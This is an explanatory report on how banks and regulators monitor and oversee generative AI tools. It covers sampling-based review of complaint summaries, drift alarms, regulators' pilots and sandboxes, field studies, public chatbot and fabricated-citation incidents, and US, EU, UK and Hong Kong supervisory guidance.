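Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. A bank could do this by testing its reviewers on planted errors before launch and by comparing the reviewed drafts with what the same staff write without the tool.

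## What deployed systems, pilots and incidents show

A bank can test its tool and reviewers before launch, but afterwards customers write letters that nobody anticipated, the vendor updates the model, and staff get used to the tool. Records from live use come closest to showing what customers experience, but they are incomplete because firms choose what to publish.

### Monitoring after launch

Bhattacharyya and colleagues want a bank to have a monitoring plan before it approves a tool. The plan specifies how often staff will check the tool, which indicators they will use, what level of each counts as bad, and what happens when an indicator reaches that level.

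Evaluating and supervising outputs depends on good logs. For each complaint summary, the log should hold the letter, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the summary and the handler's edits. A second log should record every change to the prompt, the documents or the software. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would let a bank keep records of all interactions or only a sample. A sample is enough to estimate an error rate, but the bank can't use it to find everyone else who got the same wrong answer. If a customer reports in June that the chatbot quoted last year's card fee, a bank with a complete log can find every conversation in which the chatbot used the same outdated page.

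Recording the model version matters most when a bank uses a vendor's model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose vendor upgrades a language model that the fund's trading strategy depends on. The strategy's returns could change without triggering any alarms, because no individual part of the system is broken. With dated version records, the fund could at least see that the change in returns began in the week of the upgrade.

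Next, people have to read some of the outputs. Suppose a much better complaint tool than the earlier ones writes 50,000 summaries a month, of which 50 are seriously wrong, and reviewers read a random 2%. On average, they will come across 50 × 0.02 = 1 bad summary. The chance that they come across none is

(1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 36%

Reviewers also miss errors. The last column of the table assumes that they notice 60% of the bad summaries they read.

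| Share reviewed | Summaries read | Bad ones among them, on average | Chance of finding none, perfect reviewers | Chance of finding none, 60% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 55% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.5 | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |

Reviewing 2% of summaries at ten minutes each takes 167 hours a month, and reviewing 10% takes 833. A month in which a 2% review finds no errors is weak evidence that the tool is working well.

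The same sample is even worse at showing that the tool has deteriorated. If the number of bad summaries doubled to 100, perfect reviewers would still find one or none in 40% of months. They would also find two or more in 26% of months when nothing had changed. A manager who reacted whenever reviewers found a second bad summary in a month would often be responding to chance, but waiting for a clear pattern might take several months.

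Sampling by risk makes much better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 letters mention a death, arrears or illness, and their summaries contain 30 of the 50 serious errors. If the reviewers read 500 of these summaries and 500 of the others, their sample will contain 3.2 serious errors on average, and the chance that it contains none falls from 36% to 3%. To estimate the overall error rate, the bank then has to weight the results as in the earlier test plan, counting each error in the risky group as 10 and each error in the other group as 90. It would be a mistake to use all 1,000 reviews on the risky group, because the bank would then never learn about unexpected errors in the other letters.

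Rerunning a fixed set of test letters every week and after every known change can reveal a change in the model sooner. Suppose that after a vendor's update, 18 summaries that used to pass now fail, and 4 that used to fail now pass. Run-to-run variation alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 230. But rerunning the same letters can't show that customers have started to write about something new.

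For that, banks can borrow an alarm from credit scoring, the population stability index. It compares the mix of cases today with the mix at validation:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Lenders commonly treat an index value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a major change. In the earlier test plan, 60% of letters were about fees and 2% about bereavement. If bereavement letters doubled to 4% and fee letters fell to 58%, the index would be only 0.015, too low to trigger the alarm. Yet the bank would now get 2,000 bereavement letters a month instead of 1,000, and its tool summarised these letters worst. A separate alarm for each sensitive group would catch this, but more alarms also mean more false ones. That is presumably one reason Bhattacharyya and colleagues want the plan to say how staff should decide when they have several indicators.

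Aldridge and Krawciw propose a more precise drift alarm for trading systems, based on how a system's decisions vary with costs the firm can observe. They demonstrate it on synthetic data. Complaint summaries have no such cost, so a bank can't simply copy the method to monitor them.

Complaints cost nothing to collect and can point to errors that no reviewer has sampled, but they mostly reveal errors that hurt the customer. A customer whose $35 refund the bank wrongly refuses may well complain, but one who wrongly receives it almost certainly won't. A sudden rise in complaints or staff overrides is more useful as a warning than a low number is as reassurance.

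Finally, the bank needs a fallback. It can return to the last approved version if the vendor still offers it, or switch the tool off only for bereavement letters. For a full shutdown, Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a trigger based on signals from inside the model rather than on the model's reported confidence. A bank without access to those signals needs a simpler trigger, such as one confirmed false promise of a loan. The bank also needs enough staff to take over the work. If a handler takes five minutes to summarise a letter, 50,000 letters take about 4,170 hours, the monthly work of roughly 26 full-time employees. A bank that has already cut those jobs can't realistically shut the tool down.

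### Three regulators' pilots

Regulators have set up several programmes in which firms try out or test generative tools under some outside scrutiny. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, is the best documented. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation, a subsidiary of a Singaporean government agency, accepted only AI applications that were live or about to go live. The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, not just the model.

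The participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test customer-facing tools for harmful content. Most built test cases for their own application, and the two most common ways to grade the results were human review and LLM judges. The organisers concluded that no participant already had the right test data, and that testers should also examine an application's intermediate steps. Payzun and colleagues recommend much the same approach, and the fact that a group of practitioners reached it separately lends it some support.

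One pair was Standard Chartered and the accounting firm PwC. The bank's tool drafts personalised emails that relationship managers can send to clients, and PwC UK describes the firm as the independent tester. According to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), the team had to write its own prompts to check whether the emails met the bank's requirements. Producing enough realistic and varied test cases took considerable effort and knowledge of wealth management. The team found an LLM judge powerful and flexible.

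The organisers' summary gives no error rates, so the pilot shows how firms test their tools but not how well the tools work. The pilot also provides little evidence about customer-facing tools, since 12 of the 17 applications were for internal users and 12 had a human in the loop. It became a permanent programme in July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026), so comparable results may still follow.

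The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, goes further with AI Live Testing. Firms try their tools on real customers in a controlled setting, according to Retail Banker International (2026). The FCA (2025) expected two cohorts of about 5 to 10 firms each. The first included NatWest, Monzo and Scottish Widows and ran for roughly six months. The second has eight firms, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, and covers uses such as investment guidance, payments made by AI agents and money laundering checks.

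These trials could be much more informative than Singapore's because they involve real customers, but the main results are not yet available. The second cohort finishes at the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. *AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's collection of good and poor practices, already includes some lessons from the trials and also draws on the FCA's ordinary supervision. Examples of good practice can help a bank design its controls, but to judge whether those controls work, the bank would need error rates and the number of cases they are based on.

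The Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the technology hub Cyberport opened a sandbox in August 2024 that gives banks computing power, technical help and early comments from their supervisor as they test generative AI. The first cohort included 15 uses from 10 banks. The second, announced in October 2025, included 27 from 20 banks, with more emphasis on using AI to check AI. These numbers show growing interest but don't measure accuracy, and a tool that does well in a sandbox hasn't yet been tested on the full range of customers.

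All three programmes rely on volunteers. A firm whose chatbot often makes mistakes has little reason to invite its supervisor to watch, and a firm that applies has probably already worked on its controls. Even a full set of error rates from these pilots would therefore probably understate the error rate across the industry. The FCA said it might accept more firms to make the group more representative of the sector, but it can only choose among those that apply.

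### Field studies with outcomes

Portugal's public funding agencies are one of the few cases with published numbers. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe two tools they built for EU-funded programmes. The work resembles loan processing because staff compare each applicant's claims with many documents.

The larger tool handled about 80,000 claims from people who wanted money back for home improvements such as new windows or solar panels. Each claim came with about 11 documents. GPT-4o, now an old model, extracted details like the invoice total, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered. If they matched, it marked the item "No Verification Needed"; otherwise, it flagged the item for a manual check.

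The team checked about 7,000 of these fields from 200 applications, and 88% were correct. Most of the other 12% (roughly 840 fields) were misspellings, false alarms and other mistakes that staff could easily recognise. The team estimated that staff could skip the manual check for 76% of fields. That figure is generous because it includes outputs that were wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit.

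The main concern is that the system will miss a mismatch and label the item "No Verification Needed", so the reviewer has no reason to check it. Marques and colleagues call such errors rare. But at 35 fields per application, the whole programme had about 2.8 million fields, and missing a mismatch in just 0.1% of them would have let 2,800 through. The team also prioritised avoiding false alarms, since these create work for reviewers. That makes sense for an agency with a large backlog, but it usually means missing more real problems. Checking a random sample of the items labelled "No Verification Needed" would give an estimate of how many were missed.

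The 88% may also differ from the true rate for the programme. The team spread its 200 applications evenly over five types of home improvement, so insulation and water-saving measures made up about 40% of the sample but less than 2% of all claims. Weighting the results by type would have corrected this.

Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1% after the tool was introduced. This is much less than one might expect from the 76%, because staff still had plenty of other work to do on each claim. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. They may be right, but nobody assigned claims to the tool at random. The evaluation was already under way when the tool was introduced, so the reviewers had also gained practice, and some appeals against the latest decisions may not have come in yet. Appeals also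 miss payments that should not have been made, since the people who receive them don't appeal.

The second tool summarised companies' applications for export funding, which run to more than 50 pages each. On 50 past applications that staff had summarised without AI, the similarity between the tool's summaries and theirs was 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. On 11 new applications, where staff could use the tool, it was 0.99. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Marques and colleagues present this as better alignment and more standardised work. The simpler explanation is that reviewers now submit the tool's text almost unchanged. The summaries may well be good, but the comparison can't show it, because one text is largely a copy of the other. A bank could make the same mistake if it took a low number of edits to AI-drafted credit memos as evidence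 of their quality.

Some reviewers of household claims, mainly experienced ones, estimated that the tool saved them up to 40% of their time. Others lost confidence in it after finding errors, even though most of these were minor or false alarms. One group of staff can therefore trust a tool too much while another trusts it too little, and an average override rate would hide both problems.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) provides much stronger evidence about hiring because it is based on a randomised experiment. Working with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire after evaluating the interview and a standardised test.

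Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those whom people interviewed, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The last two figures are more convincing than the first, because a recruiter who reads a flattering transcript might make more offers to unsuitable people. In that case, more of the new employees should have left early. But those who started were about as likely to stay as those whom people had interviewed, since starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion.

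When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI interview. But about 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected about 7% of the interviews.

Unlike the complaint summary, the study has a later event to compare with. It provides less evidence about individual outputs, since an agent could ask some applicants a misleading question and still do better on average. Thirty days is also a short time in a job. Because people made every hiring decision, the results don't apply to a tool that scores or rejects applicants itself.

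### Failures that became public

Public incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. We would expect one published ruling from about 100 wrong answers if one in 100 led to a ruling, or from about 100,000 if one in 100,000 did. Nobody knows the actual share, and it must vary a lot with how much money is at stake and how persistent the customer is. The details of a case are still useful because they show which checks existed and where they failed.

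The best-known ruling concerns Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that said customers could not claim after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that Moffatt could have checked the page. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay him about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

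The only visible check on the chatbot's answer was the page it linked to, so a bereaved customer had to do the checking. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the company's own policy pages would probably have revealed the contradiction, and an entailment detector can now do this automatically. Instead, Moffatt discovered the error when the airline turned down his claim, and he could prove it because he had kept a screenshot. The ruling doesn't describe how the chatbot worked, and given the date, it may not have used a large language model. This hardly matters for liability, because the tribunal's reasoning concerned the statement rather than the software.

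Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Professionals were involved at every stage, but after the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to a law professor whose work he knew. The report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

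The report should have had at least two checks before publication, Deloitte's quality review and the client's reading. Apparently neither included looking up the references, which takes a few minutes per reference and requires no expertise. Rudge found the problem because he happened to know the field. A reader without that knowledge would have seen an ordinary footnote, much as a loan committee would see nothing unusual in a wrong operating margin.

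In finance, the clearest public example involves a wrong conclusion from monitoring rather than a wrong answer to a customer. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors.

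The bank used the number of calls as an indicator but apparently read too much into it. Calls can fall because the bot solves customers' problems, because customers give up, or because it is a quiet month. Overtime pointed the other way, and employees saw this before managers acted on it. If the cuts had gone ahead, the bank would also have lost some of the people it needed as a fallback.

In all three cases, outsiders or staff exposed the problem, rather than a formal check. But the public rarely hears about the errors that formal checks catch, such as an invented reference that a Deloitte reviewer might delete before the client sees it, so these cases don't show that formal checks never work.

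Public cases from finance are especially scarce. In November 2026, Aldridge and Krawciw based their proposals for financial firms partly on three documented cases: a trading strategy that uses a language model, the forced sell-off at a $45 billion fund where people made the investment decisions, and Air Canada's chatbot case. Banks' chatbots have almost certainly given customers wrong answers too, but when a bank settles a complaint with an apology and a small refund, there is no ruling to study.

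## What supervisors ask for and what firms report doing

Supervisors see more of these failures than the public does because they can ask a bank for complaint files and test results that it would never publish. They rarely reveal what they find at a particular bank, but they do publish the questions they ask, and firms describe their own practice in interviews and surveys. These sources can show that a bank is required to test its chatbot, or says it does the testing, but not that the tests catch wrong answers.

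### The US guidance leaves generative models out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and OCC now define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". In a footnote, they exclude generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

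Under the same footnote, each bank must still decide, through its own risk management, what controls the excluded tools need. The agencies also promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore shouldn't fault a bank just because it never formally validated its complaint tool, but she could if the bank had used the tool to tell thousands of customers that they paid late and nobody had checked.

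SR 26-2 can cover one model used in a loan application but not another. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslips and enters their monthly income into a scorecard. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model. Yet the agencies list the quality of a model's inputs among the things that make it risky, so whoever validates the scorecard has good reason to check how often the language model misreads a payslip. If the language model instead writes a paragraph about the applicant for a loan officer, its output doesn't feed into a scorecard, so the validator no longer has that reason to check it.

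The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew several older documents, including the examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* calls SR 11-7's removal sensible but objects that nothing replaced it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative tools and who challenges the results, and the bank now has to guess which answers they will accept. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to address the risks, even if the technology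 changes too fast for definitive guidance.

Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, writes that by early summer the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination. Examiners reportedly asked about higher-risk uses such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, mainly to gather facts, and had not yet required particular practices. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported, based on six unnamed sources, that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

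In April the agencies also said they would ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk management, particularly about banks' use of generative AI and agents. By early December the request did not appear to have been published.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, helps its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, not for machines that outperform people at everything. AI helped to prepare the document, and the OCC notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

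The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the complaint tool.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A question about the complaint tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | May it only summarise letters, or also propose refunds? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output is unfit for its purpose | What happens to a widow whose bereavement goes missing? |
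| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Does a handler approve each summary before anyone acts on it? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the tool and who answers for it | Which manager receives the monthly error rate? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Who summarises the letters if the tool is off for a week? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last test whether handlers notice omissions? |

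The OCC's general principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a use grow. In one illustrative method, a bank may sort uses into risk tiers by those consequences, how much agency the software has, and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, such as whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, and what the tool has permission to do.

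The same language model could then fall into several tiers at one bank. If it drafts the staff newsletter, a mistake does little harm. If it summarises complaints for a handler, an omission may lead the handler to refuse a customer's refund, although the bank can reopen the case. If it refuses refunds by itself, the same omission affects the customer without anyone reviewing the decision first, and the bank may never learn of it.

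When the classification includes human oversight, a bank can make a tool look less risky by adding a reviewer. The lower tier can then justify less testing, including of the reviewer. In the earlier examples, the complaint tool made serious errors in 5.8% of summaries, and a handler corrected about 45 of every 100 bad ones. That would still leave serious errors in about 3.2% of summaries, so the review helps but doesn't remove the need for testing. It would be safer to classify the tool as if nobody reviewed its outputs, and to lower the tier only after the bank has measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

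The framework is flexible about the kind of human review. Morrison Foerster explains that the level of involvement may depend on the consequences, the tool's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible and how many outputs it produces. A larger number of outputs makes a bank more tempted to give up individual approval, but it also means a systematic error would reach more customers. Even a two-minute check of 50,000 summaries a month would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten full-time employees.

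The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The OCC also thinks that some principles of model risk management may be instructive, adapted to factors such as how fast the model changes, whether its outputs vary between runs and how far the bank depends on a vendor. A bank could use this flexibility to argue for more testing or less. If the vendor updates the model every month, the bank might test it every month, or it might decide that a full validation is pointless because next month's model will be different. Monthly testing is better for anything that affects customers, but the OCC's wording doesn't require it.

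The passage on monitoring is more demanding because it covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An examiner applying it could ask how many tests support a bank's claim that its chatbot never promises a loan. If the chatbot made no such promise in 300 tests, the true rate could still be almost 1%.

The OCC does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An invented figure in a credit memo counts as credit risk and a misleading answer to a customer as compliance risk, so each problem goes to people who understand it. The drawback is that a faulty vendor update could damage the memos, the complaint summaries and the chatbot in the same week, and three departments would each report a small problem. Under SR 26-2, it is sound practice to assess the combined risk of predictive models, including what several models have in common. The November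 framework does not require adding up the risks from AI.

The OCC's framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks and doesn't require them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most banks will presumably still read it closely, since it is the best available guide to what an OCC examiner might ask.

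### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. It covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, the states were moving AI oversight into routine supervision, which gives banks and other financial firms clearer expectations for documenting their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

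The 79% figure overstates the playbook's reach, because it counts banks rather than loans or customers, and several of the largest US banks have national charters. But small banks may need the playbook most, because few have a model risk department and the federal agencies intended SR 26-2 for banks many times their size.

Asking banks for a set of documents also favours those that are good at producing them. Suppose one bank can show an inventory of its AI tools, a signed policy and an approval form for every summary. Another has a two-page policy and a spreadsheet of 400 summaries that two employees graded last month, finding 23 serious errors. The second bank knows far more about its tool, and an examiner can tell the two apart by asking for the latest error count, how many outputs were checked and what the bank changed as a result.

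### Should a bank validate Copilot?

Banks have disagreed over whether to validate Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant based on OpenAI's models. Staff use it for tasks ranging from emails to analysis, so it isn't obvious what a validator would test. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (2026), a feature on the trade site Risk.net, describes risk managers asking what counts as a model. Most banks classified Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, which let them skip the validation that SR 11-7 required. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default while SR 11-7 was still in force, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a later opinion piece on the same site.

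There are reasonable arguments for skipping validation of tools like Copilot. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", meaning the general-purpose model underneath such tools. Users can try Copilot on any task they think of, so a validation report would cover only a small sample of its uses, and it could be out of date after the next update. The report might also reassure people who would otherwise have checked the output. Delay is risky too, because staff who can't use an approved assistant may paste the bank's documents into one on their own phones, where the bank keeps no log.

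Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, makes the opposite case in a paper that Risk.net summarises. He wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before use. He concedes that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional way and that no validation of a generative tool can be exhaustive. He wants the bank's existing process to bring problems like hallucination and opacity to light. A tool in the model inventory has an owner, a written record of its weaknesses, and someone who must decide whether those weaknesses are acceptable, all of which a tool classed as a productivity tool may lack.

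The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are partly talking about different things. The AI head is right about the foundation model, but a bank can validate a particular use of it, as Payzun and colleagues recommend. The "productivity tool" label is weak because it describes the product and not the use. An analyst might ask Copilot for a better subject line, then for a summary of a manufacturer's accounts, and paste the summary into a credit memo. The software is the same, but the summary can influence a loan. If the bank's inventory lists Copilot only as an office program, the bank has not tested that use and may not know about it.

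Sharma would add two controls to validation. One is a library of approved prompts, which makes the tool easier to test because the instructions no longer vary. With 20 approved prompts, 200 test documents for each and ten minutes to grade each output, one round of testing takes about 667 hours. The documents still vary, so the library removes only one source of unexpected outputs, and users lose much of the freedom that made the assistant attractive.

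The other control is a human in the loop, which Sharma calls "the single most important control" against risks such as hallucination. He bases his recommendation to validate on tests whose results he has not published, for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the validation or the reviewer contributed. In Takano's experiment, three quarters of the résumés still contained unsupported claims after review, which gives little support for ranking human review first. If a bank treats its reviewers as the main safeguard, it should test them with planted errors when it validates the software.

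On balance, Sharma's side has the better argument for uses that affect a customer, a loan or a job, though the AI head's side is more convincing about emails and meeting notes. Validating by default, as Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did, at least makes someone justify each exemption. Their experience shows that some form of validation is feasible, but not that it found any errors. Banks could also borrow a compromise from SR 26-2. When a business need is urgent, a bank may use a predictive model before validation is complete, provided that it pays more attention to the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them and adds controls such as restricting the model's use. A bank could have launched Copilot on those terms, for instance by banning its use in credit memos until someone had tested it on that task.

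Risk.net warns that banks that drop validation may regret it, because supervisors could codify generative AI practice once it matures, as they did for models in SR 11-7. This prediction is partly right so far, since the OCC has written down what its examiners may look at but has avoided making any of it a requirement.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses, which include software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness and software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A credit memo about a manufacturer probably falls outside the credit category because the borrower is a company, and complaint summaries aren't on the list.

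Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the lender or employer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

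Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop may sometimes be enough. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A recruiter could have the training, the authority and a stop button and still approve nearly everything. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since participants in the European Commission's experiment followed the biased AI as often as the fair one despite a warning.

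The recruitment process that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues describe in their November 2026 paper shows what an employer might have to demonstrate. The software could omit an applicant's foreign degree when it extracts facts from her CV, and so score her below the cut-off. The recruiter can overrule the shortlist but has no reason to, because the process never shows recruiters the rejected applicant or the missing degree. To show that its oversight is effective, the employer would need to let recruiters compare the extracted facts with the original CV and give them time to review a sample of rejected applicants. It would also need to record how often they reinstate someone, although a record of no reinstatements could mean either that the software works very well or that recruiters aren't checking its decisions.

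These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers and lenders therefore have about another year before anyone can enforce Article 14 against the provider of their tools. Nobody yet knows what evidence of effective oversight a regulator or court will accept.

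### Britain and Hong Kong

British supervisors define a model differently from their American counterparts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks, published SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk management. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Under its definition, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. The complaint tool would therefore arguably count as a model at a large British bank, although it falls outside SR 26-2 in the United States. If so, it would need independent validation, one of the statement's five principles.

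The authority asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on business decisions, even when these methods don't count as models. The American definition of a model excludes such methods, although the OCC's example of a risky tool is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's August 2024 circular on consumer protection and generative AI asks banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using such tools with customers, so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. Banks should also tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI and, as far as practicable, let them opt out or ask for a person to step in. If customers cannot opt out, banks should give them a way to request a review.

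The two approaches have different weaknesses. A British bank can classify the complaint tool as a model and still have no later outcome against which its validators can check the summaries. In Hong Kong, a customer can ask for a review only if she suspects an error. The widow would probably notice a letter telling her that she had paid late, but she could not know that a summary had left out her husband's death. The circular also sets no error rate at which the early stage ends. A bank could drop individual approval after six months without reported errors, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many errors its reviewers would have noticed.

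The British approach suits internal staff tools, since customers don't see their outputs. For a chatbot, the right to reach a person probably matters more than the definition of a model, because customers can still use that right after an error the validators did not foresee.

### What firms report

Surveys of firms are much better at counting AI tools than at describing how firms check them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the 118 British financial firms that responded already used AI of some kind. Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of the uses these firms reported. The survey is two years old, so the share of generative uses is almost certainly higher now.

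If the respondents were a random sample, the 75% would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Sampling error probably matters less than which firms chose to answer. A firm with an AI team can easily fill in a questionnaire about AI, while one that lets staff use chatbots without a policy may not know how to answer. The respondents were also reporting to their own supervisors, so they had a reason to describe their controls favorably.

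The same survey shows how hard it is to find out whether firms keep a person in each decision. Respondents said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. A person does not necessarily approve every decision in the other 98%, which includes software that makes no decisions and software that decides routine cases itself and passes only ambiguous ones to staff. The percentages also count uses rather than customers, so an autonomous tool that answers 100,000 people a month has the same weight as a program that five analysts use once a week.

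American accounts describe the same caution but don't quantify it. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) discusses a report in which the OCC supported banks' "measured approach" to generative AI and agents, which keeps human oversight in the workflow. Most uses concerned productivity and customer experience. In wealth management, however, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that firms use AI more than ever but few have clear policies on human oversight. Both accounts can be true, since large banks have whole departments for risk management, while an advisory firm may have one compliance officer. Staff may also review outputs without a written policy, or ignore the policy they have.

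It is even harder to know how many firms test their generative tools, because "testing" can mean almost anything. The banks that called Copilot a productivity tool may well have tried it out with a few hundred employees first, and they could truthfully say they tested it before launch, as could a bank that had graded 4,000 outputs against source documents. A questionnaire could distinguish between the two by asking how many outputs people graded in the past three months, how many had serious errors, and how many of those the usual reviewer had already approved.
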